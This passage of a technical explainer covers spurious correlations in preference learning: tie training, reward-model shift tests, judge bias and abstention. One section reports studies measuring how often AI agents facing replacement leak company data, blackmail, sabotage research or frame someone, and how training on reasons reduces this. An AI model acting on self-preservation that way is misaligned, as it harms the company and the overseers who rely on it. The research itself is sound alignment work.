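Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 2. A label favouring A pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12, while a label favouring B pulls them together with a strength of 0.88. If the two labels are equally likely, the gap shrinks on average until it reaches zero. If the two responses have identical core features, training can close the gap only by reducing the spurious weights.

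An ordinary comparison in which the better response has less of the spurious feature also lowers the spurious weight. But the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the weight drops below zero, so too many such pairs could make the model avoid a feature it should ignore. Someone also has to know which feature to target, as with some edited examples.

To see the effect of ties in the example with weights of 0.37, let ties make up 25% of the training pairs and differ by plus or minus 2 in the spurious feature alone. Their average difference is zero and their average squared difference is 4. The entries of μ fall to 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. In Σ, the core entry becomes 0.75 × 1.04 = 0.78, the off-diagonal entries become 0.03, and the spurious entry becomes 0.78 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.78. The weights must therefore satisfy

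0.78w₁ + 0.03w₂ = 0.30 and 0.03w₁ + 1.78w₂ = 0.30,

which gives w₁ = 0.38 and w₂ = 0.16. Accuracy on the original pairs falls from 61% to 60%, and accuracy after the reversal rises from 50% to 54%. A model that used only the core feature would score 58% on both.

The spurious weight depends strongly on the size of the difference within each tie. If the ties differed by 4 instead of 2, the weight would fall to 0.06. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons, λ their average squared spurious difference, and s² the same quantity for the ties. If every spurious feature varies equally and independently, ties multiply the spurious weights by at most αλ/(αλ + (1 − α)s²). This bound is 0.44 in the example.

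The ties also raise the core weight from 0.370 to 0.378, closer to the 0.385 it would have without any spurious feature. In simulations with five core and five spurious features, Moya and colleagues found that enough ties brought the core weights about 80% of the way to their values in a model without spurious features.

The guarantee requires that score differences are small, that tied pairs have exactly equal core features, and that adding ties does not strengthen the remaining pull on the spurious weights. Exact equality seems less important in practice, since simulated ties still worked when their core features differed slightly (an average squared difference of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features).

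### Tests on networks and hotel recommendations

Neural networks don't have separate core and spurious features. To test such networks, Moya and colleagues generated items with a hidden quality and described each item by ten noisy core features and several spurious ones. They scrambled all the features with a fixed random network, then trained a second network on comparisons between the scrambled items.

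Without ties, accuracy after the spurious features were reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, though they helped little with small training sets. The experiment was a difficult test because one spurious feature tracked quality with far less noise than any core feature did, so the 25% accuracy without ties should not be read as typical of such training.

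The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality at 0.99 in training. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 comparisons, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the enlarged dataset.

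The experiment used two kinds of tie, both built from pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best value for every spurious detail and the other had the worst. In an uninformative tie, the spurious details followed quality as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
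|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, a quarter of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of training data, but models trained with the informative ties scored almost ten points higher after the reversal than those trained with the other kind. The extra data therefore doesn't fully explain why models trained with ties did better than those trained without them. The models probably still rely somewhat on the spurious details, since a model that ignored them should score about the same on all three tests.

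When ties made up only 10% of the data, accuracy after the reversal rose by 11.4 points, and when they made up half, it reached 86.4%. The evidence is limited to one small model and an artificial task in which the researchers knew every spurious detail. They have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

For real data, Moya and colleagues suggest changing a known spurious feature directly, or rewriting responses to vary likely ones, such as length and formatting, without changing the content. If nobody can name a likely feature, they suggest pairing responses across prompts, which can vary many spurious features at once.

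### When judges see only apparent quality

Ties help only if the judges can recognise equal quality. Critics of tie training object that human judges often see only how good a response looks, not how good it is. In the running example, suppose a judge unknowingly scores responses by adding three times the second feature to the first. That judge considers (3, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, and training on this tie imposes 3w₁ = w₂, which gives the weights the same 1 to 3 ratio as in the fitted classifier.

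The researchers accept this limit. They propose tie training for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback, and do not claim that it corrects wrong feedback. They also point out that judges can often do better with more effort. Two answers that tie after a careful check may still differ in how convincing they look at first glance, and training on these ties makes the model give less weight to first impressions. But the model can't become more reliable than the careful check.

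Asking judges to pick a winner in every close case would be riskier than allowing ties. When two responses are almost equally good, even a slight preference for long answers could decide the choice, and training on those comparisons would strengthen the bias.

### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues ask which ties from a large pool are worth training on. They measure spurious reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score difference, then calculate how much each tie would reduce it. The reduction depends on how far apart the model scores the two responses and on the direction in which the tie moves the weights. Some ties move the weights in the wrong direction and increase the reliance.

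Calculating this exactly requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. A much easier rule to apply is to score every tie with a model trained on comparisons alone and keep those with the largest gap m, ignoring its sign. If the spurious differences within the ties are Gaussian and have the same pattern of variation as in the training data, the expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.2.

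In the linear simulations, 100 ties chosen by this rule worked as well as about 300 chosen at random. The researchers also tested the rule on two tasks with the same Llama model. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the safer of two responses was always the better one. It usually contained more emojis than the other response in training, but fewer in the test. To make a tie, a program deleted the emojis from the safe response and paired the result with the original.

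| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Accuracy was measured after the spurious correlation reversed. On the hotel task, training on 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than training on 750 random ones. The rule that needs little compute did about as well as the compute-heavy calculation on the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

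If human judges report the ties, the rule could favour their mistakes. When someone reports a tie between a good response and a bad one, a model that recognises the difference gives them very different scores, which makes the rule favour that pair. The experiments avoided this problem because a program built the ties without changing the core content. With human-reported ties, a second person should check the pairs with the largest gaps before training. The method also doesn't specify how many ties to use.

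### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

Earlier work had already shown that reward models have trouble under distribution shift. In 2023, Clymer and colleagues published GENIES, a collection of tests drawn from 69 constructed shifts. They found that reward models trained in the usual way did not reliably learn to judge whether a response followed its instructions, and tended to favour text that resembled ordinary internet writing.

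More recent models still transfer unevenly between datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with about 8 billion parameters on preferences labelled by smaller models. They then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but with different prompts, writing styles and labelling rules. A Qwen model trained on one harmlessness dataset beat its small teacher by 1.48 points on new examples from that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another. A model can also beat its teacher on unfamiliar data while being much less accurate than it was on familiar data, because the teacher may do worse there too.

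Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes from the original model's internal features during training. When the model was trained on one helpfulness dataset, the penalty raised its gain on another from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one Qwen model still scored 2.61 points below its small teacher on a new dataset, so preserving the original features does not guarantee that a model will generalise.

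Another approach makes reward models insensitive to chosen kinds of change. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) does this for shortcuts such as length and an agreeable tone, and reports consistently higher accuracy on several out-of-distribution tasks.

The choice between a reward model and DPO also matters, even though both amount to logistic regression in the linear case. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which both fit the training comparisons perfectly. In that setting, DPO's scores, which come from the language model's own probabilities, do not generalise to tokens (words or parts of words) absent from training.

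A consistent labelling error in one narrow area could affect judgements far outside it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful response was labelled "better". The preference for harm carried over to open-ended questions on general topics. A benign preference about politeness, trained in the same way as a control, did not carry over.

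### What comparisons must include

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison as a small experiment, with the prompt and two responses as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. They ask when such data can predict choices between responses that nobody has compared. Their conditions are sufficient, though not strictly necessary:

- The recorded choice is the person's actual preference for that pair.
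- Nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a person sees and what that person prefers.
- A set of underlying features captures everything about the text that affects the preference.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

In the running example, the last condition holds in theory but not in practice, because a high first feature almost never appears with a low second one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such gaps using UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings of truthfulness and instruction following. They scored each response by weighting truthfulness one quarter and instruction following three quarters, and counted the response with the higher score as better. They then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data and tested on pairs where the correlation was negative.

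| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Both features were core, so a strong correlation between features can do harm even when neither is spurious. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

The second condition fails easily when people judge answers to their own questions. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could wrongly predict that other people share the experts' taste. To study this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used comparisons in which some judges cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three model designs scored below 55% when the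 pairings were swapped. Accuracy rose as the groups' prompts overlapped more. Separate outputs for the two groups also helped, as did training the shared features not to reveal which group was judging.

They recommend assigning prompts to judges at random and deliberately varying features that usually occur together. Informative ties are one way to do this, because they contain combinations of features that ordinary data collection rarely produces. Where random assignment is impractical, asking judges for their reasons can reveal what they were trying to assess.

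### Training on stated reasons

Developers can also put reasons directly into the training data. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two language models first trained on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both models then trained on the same examples of those preferences. On unrelated topics, the first model preferred cheaper items and the second took more pro-American positions. The examples fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model applied to new topics.

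Their larger test examined whether AI agents that learn they may be replaced would try to prevent it by harmful means, such as leaking company data. The training examples were short conversations, so the test differed substantially from the training data. Some models first trained on documents explaining the intended behaviour and the reasons for it. The table shows how often the agents acted harmfully.

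| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. With many more examples, though, the Qwen3 model reached almost zero without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. Reasons may matter most when examples are scarce.

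Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the documents. One listed five rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules instead. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the detailed rules.

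Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model declining similar opportunities reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

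Those training scenarios closely resembled the test. To create a larger shift, the researchers trained the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this data gave a rate of about 1%, matching the best result from 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole gap to better reasoning.

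Training a model on documents about good behaviour does not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that chose well and explained why with a second trained on documents about AI systems that chose badly and a third trained on neither. The three differed on questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores on realistic agent tasks were indistinguishable.

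OpenAI deliberately left out the usual safety training, whereas Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the intended behaviour. The documents also described invented incidents instead of the principles the model itself should follow. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a later study of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, likewise found that training on example conversations instilled traits that held out of distribution. A developer who writes down reasons should therefore still collect examples of how to act on them.

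## Checking that a repair holds on the next shift

A repaired classifier can score almost 100% on the kind of data used to repair it and fail again when the class means move elsewhere. The table shows this for four sets of weights that all classify nearly every training point correctly. The fitted classifier has weights (1, 3), and the repair from one label at the centre of the rotated positive class has weights (2, 1). Marking the first feature as relevant gives (1, 0), and marking the second by mistake gives (0, 1).

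| Weights | Rotated | Offset | Faded | Reversed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| (2, 1) | 100% | 52% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The rule (2, 1) fails on the offset and reversed sets because it still puts weight on the second feature. In the offset set, the negative mean (−4, 12) scores −8 + 12 = 4, which is 1.8 standard deviations on the wrong side of the boundary. The rule classifies only about 4% of the negative points correctly there, and about 4% of both classes in the reversed set. A developer who tested it only on the training, rotated and faded distributions would find nothing wrong, because its accuracy is at least 99.98% on all three.

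Labelling the point (−4, 12) instead would have produced a better repair. This point is the centre of the negative class in both the offset and reversed sets, and labelling it has the same effect as the edited example described earlier. With the resulting weights, roughly (1, 0.16), the classifier scores about 98% on the reversed set, 99% on the offset set and 100% on the rotated set. In this example, a repair carries over from the reversed set to the rotated set, but not from the rotated set to the reversed set.

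Only new labels help on the swapped set, and passing tests on the other four sets gives no protection there.

### Choosing the test data

Someone with labels from several shifts should use some of them for the repair and keep at least one whole shift for testing. Setting aside random examples from every shift is not enough, because the repair will already have used data of the same kind. In the running example, (2, 1) would pass a test on more rotated points but fail one on a handful of reversed points.

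*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. One was a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.997 on held-out examples from datasets used in training. On datasets left out of training entirely, its AUC was 0.912, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

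With several datasets, a developer can train on each one and test on all the others. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) does this for reward models that judge text together with images. Such models can learn to judge from the text alone, which works on familiar data but not on other data. A training method meant to counter this shortcut raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six pairings of different training and test datasets.

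Accuracy needs to be reported for each class and group as well as overall. On the offset set, (2, 1) scored 52%, an average of 100% and 4%. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with real shifts, a model that identifies land use from satellite images scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Even a good result for every group may not last if the data change within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) found that existing robust training methods consistently failed when the examples within a small group shifted. Test examples for a small group should therefore come from more than one source if possible.

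At least one test should reverse the spurious correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues found that many popular benchmarks do not do this. The reversal also has to be strong enough. Suppose the first feature's mean stays at 4 while the second feature's mean moves below zero. The rule (2, 1) would pass a mild reversal, since it still scores 96% when the second mean is −4, but its score falls to 50% at −8 and 4% at −12. If reversed examples are hard to find, people can make them by editing ordinary ones.

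*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which an object's shape determined its label and its colour matched the label in up to 98% of training cases. At 98%, a classifier trained in the ordinary way approached 99% accuracy in training but scored 14% when the colours were reversed. A rule that used only shape scored about 85% whether or not the colours were reversed. A perfect repair would therefore lower the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data by about 14 points, so a small loss there does not prove that a repair has failed.

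A large loss of accuracy on the original distribution can mean that the repair has gone too far. Training only on the reversed set gives weights of (1, −3), which score 100% on that set and 0% on the original distribution. The original test set should therefore stay in use after the repair.

### Whether a fix for one shift helps with another

Models that combine vision and language show both effects. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 types of misleading cue from real image questions. In one, a model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for someone skiing. They fine-tuned models on some types and tested them on others. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Random guessing would score about 41% on the misleading images.

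| Fine-tuning data | Real images with unseen types of cue | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The fix carried over to types of cue absent from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to pay more attention to the whole scene. But in the generated images, the most obvious cue always pointed to a wrong answer, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers, as the weights (1, −3) do. The 14-point loss on ordinary images would fit that explanation.

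*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods using more than 100,000 image models. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, even if they were designed for only one. Simple changes to the training images, such as random distortions, worked best overall. Spurious correlations were the hardest shift, even though 1% of the training examples in those tests contradicted the correlation.

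Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion for language models. They fine-tuned models to judge how two sentences relate and tested them repeatedly during training on seven shifted datasets, to see whether a model that did unusually well on one, given its accuracy on familiar data, also did well on another. They found no consistent pattern, and results on the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. One version of the 30-billion-parameter language model OPT scored 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7% on another, where chance was 50%.

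These two results are compatible because Jeon and colleagues compared methods by their averages over many datasets, while Boglioni and colleagues compared stages within individual training runs. A method that has done well on many shifts is a sensible first choice, but the model it produces still needs to be tested.

#### Repairs that move the problem

Removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not change trivia accuracy, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.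 Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change either, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the repair a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the problem, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the language model goes on to write new responses, which can differ from the fixed set in ways that depend on the model being trained. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select from their responses, and then measuring answer length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as well as quality.

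### How many test labels are needed

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a repair has raised accuracy on a new shift from 50% to 60%. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated samples. If a share p of n labelled examples is classified correctly, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

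With 60 correct out of 100, the interval is 50.2% to 69.1%, which just excludes 50%. But a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% will often get fewer than 60 right. The table shows how many correct predictions are needed to put the whole interval above 50%, and how often such a classifier would get that many.

| Test labels | Correct predictions needed | Chance of reaching it if the true accuracy is 60% |
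|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 34% |
| 100 | 60 | 54% |
| 200 | 114 | 83% |
| 300 | 167 | 94% |

About 200 labels for each class or group whose accuracy matters is a reasonable minimum, so a test with four groups needs about 800. The labelled examples should be a random sample from each group. Points chosen because two rules disagree on them would give a misleading estimate of accuracy.

Large differences need far fewer labels. Ten labels from the reversed set are plenty to tell a rule that scores 4% from one that scores 100%, but too few to show that accuracy is high. Ten correct predictions out of ten give an interval from 72% to 100%, and the lower end reaches 95% only at 73 out of 73.

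The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an interval from 100% to 100% after those ten predictions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred examples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the simpler interval consistently captured the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval's capture rate was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, and its lowest was 89%, with only 11 examples.

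Methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled data are not a safe substitute for testing on labelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods failed on datasets whose groups involved a strong spurious correlation, but not when the researchers formed groups without one. These methods are therefore least reliable when a shift involves a strong spurious correlation, which is when testing is most needed.

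### Judges who make the same mistake every time

A majority vote reduces random mistakes, but it can make systematic ones more likely to decide the result. Suppose that whenever the two features conflict, each label has a 60% chance of wrongly following the second feature. The majority is then wrong 68% of the time with five labels, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101.

If the same judges also label the rotated test set by the second feature, the rule (0, 1) appears to score 100% and the correct rule (1, 0) appears to score 0%. Test labels should therefore come from people who have more time or better information than those who gave the feedback.

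Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this kind of bias in data used to train several reward models. When only one of two responses had a structured format, such as a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. The researchers also made pairs of responses that differed mainly in format, and the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of them.

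A modest bias can have this effect without growing stronger. If two responses are otherwise equally good, a 65.5% choice rate for the structured one corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that learns this difference adds 0.64 to the score of every structured response, so it scores the structured response higher unless other differences outweigh the format.

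Whether a preference for structured answers counts as an error depends on how much the structure helps readers. New judges preferred structure in the controlled pairs about as often as the reward models did, so comparing the models with those judges would not have revealed a problem. But for vague answers and technical jargon, the models disagreed with the majority of judges in more than half of the pairs. Training on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse reduced the average disagreement across five features from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

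Sycophancy also shows why an overall average can miss a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that judges may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for a general preference for agreement in three datasets of human judgements, but found one only for particular combinations of claims, users and instructions. A developer should therefore check for the bias separately in each combination, and have someone other than the prompt's author judge at least some of the answers.

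Rechecking every old judgement would take a lot of work. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to choose which ones to recheck. The method estimates how each training label affects a reward model's performance on a small set of comparisons chosen to expose a bias, such as a preference for long answers. People then re-examine the labels whose estimated effects look most suspicious.

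#### Using what the judge believed

A judge's mistaken feedback may still be useful if the developer knows why the judge was wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Taken at face value, this feedback rewards holding the hand in front of the ball, but a developer who knows that the judges thought they saw a grasp can infer that they value grasping.

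In the mathematical version, the value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback follows the same formula but uses the features they believe are present. A developer who knows those beliefs can infer the weights from the feedback, then apply them to the features that are actually present.

The judge from the discussion of ties unknowingly scores responses by x₁ + 3x₂. Suppose this judge cares only about quality, which is really x₁, but believes it is x₁ + 3x₂. The judge gives the response (0, 1) a score of 3 because they believe it has 3 units of quality, so they value each unit of quality at 1. The response's real quality is 0, so its corrected score is 0, whereas taking the original score at face value would give the second feature a weight of 3. Correcting all the scores in this way gives the weights (1, 0).

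Some feedback remains ambiguous even when we know the judge's beliefs. If the judge cares about quality and safety but believes that every response shown has equal amounts of both, the scores show only their combined value. Adding a response the judge believes is high in quality but low in safety would show how much the judge values each. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if combinations of the judge's beliefs about the examples cover all the mixtures of features that can occur.

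Developers rarely know exactly what a judge believed. In theoretical work, Lang and Forré show that a broader model can be enough if it can represent the judge's real beliefs. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model but have not tested this.

### When to ask instead of predict

Testing can't cover every kind of input the model will later see. When an input falls outside the tests, the model can abstain or pass the question to a person. A common approach is to abstain when confidence is low, but the fitted classifier makes many of its worst mistakes with high confidence, so this approach misses them.

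A safer approach compares several rules that all fit the training data and predicts only when they agree. If one of the rules is correct, every such prediction is correct too. In the table, the first approach uses the fitted classifier but abstains on points within eight standard deviations of its boundary, which affects almost none of the training points. The second predicts only when the signs of the two features agree.

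| Test set | Confidence limit: share answered | Confidence limit: accuracy when answering | Agreement: share answered | Agreement: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Offset | 99% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Faded | 0% | – | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 98% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Swapped | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the confidence limit, the model answers almost every question on the reversed set and gets them all wrong. It also abstains on the faded set, where the fitted classifier would have been right 90% of the time. Requiring the competing rules to agree avoids every error on the four sets where the labelling rule held. In a deep network, these rules could be the output heads trained by DivDis or ACE, but the guarantee fails if none of the heads has learned the correct rule.

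Asking has an advantage over abstaining, because a correct answer also shows which rule to keep. On the reversed set, one answer would rule out the sign of the second feature, and the model would not need to ask about later points. If two rules disagree and nothing favours either, a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. Asking is then worthwhile even for a single prediction if a mistake is more than twice as bad as having to ask. If giving no answer is safe, abstaining is better when nobody can answer in time or when the same feature is likely to mislead the person available.

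Neither approach helps on the swapped set, where the inputs look familiar and the competing rules agree. The only protection is to keep asking people about a small random sample of ordinary inputs, including ones the model is confident about. Each check can be short, because five answers are usually enough to reveal a complete swap. How often to repeat it depends on how long the developer can tolerate wrong predictions.
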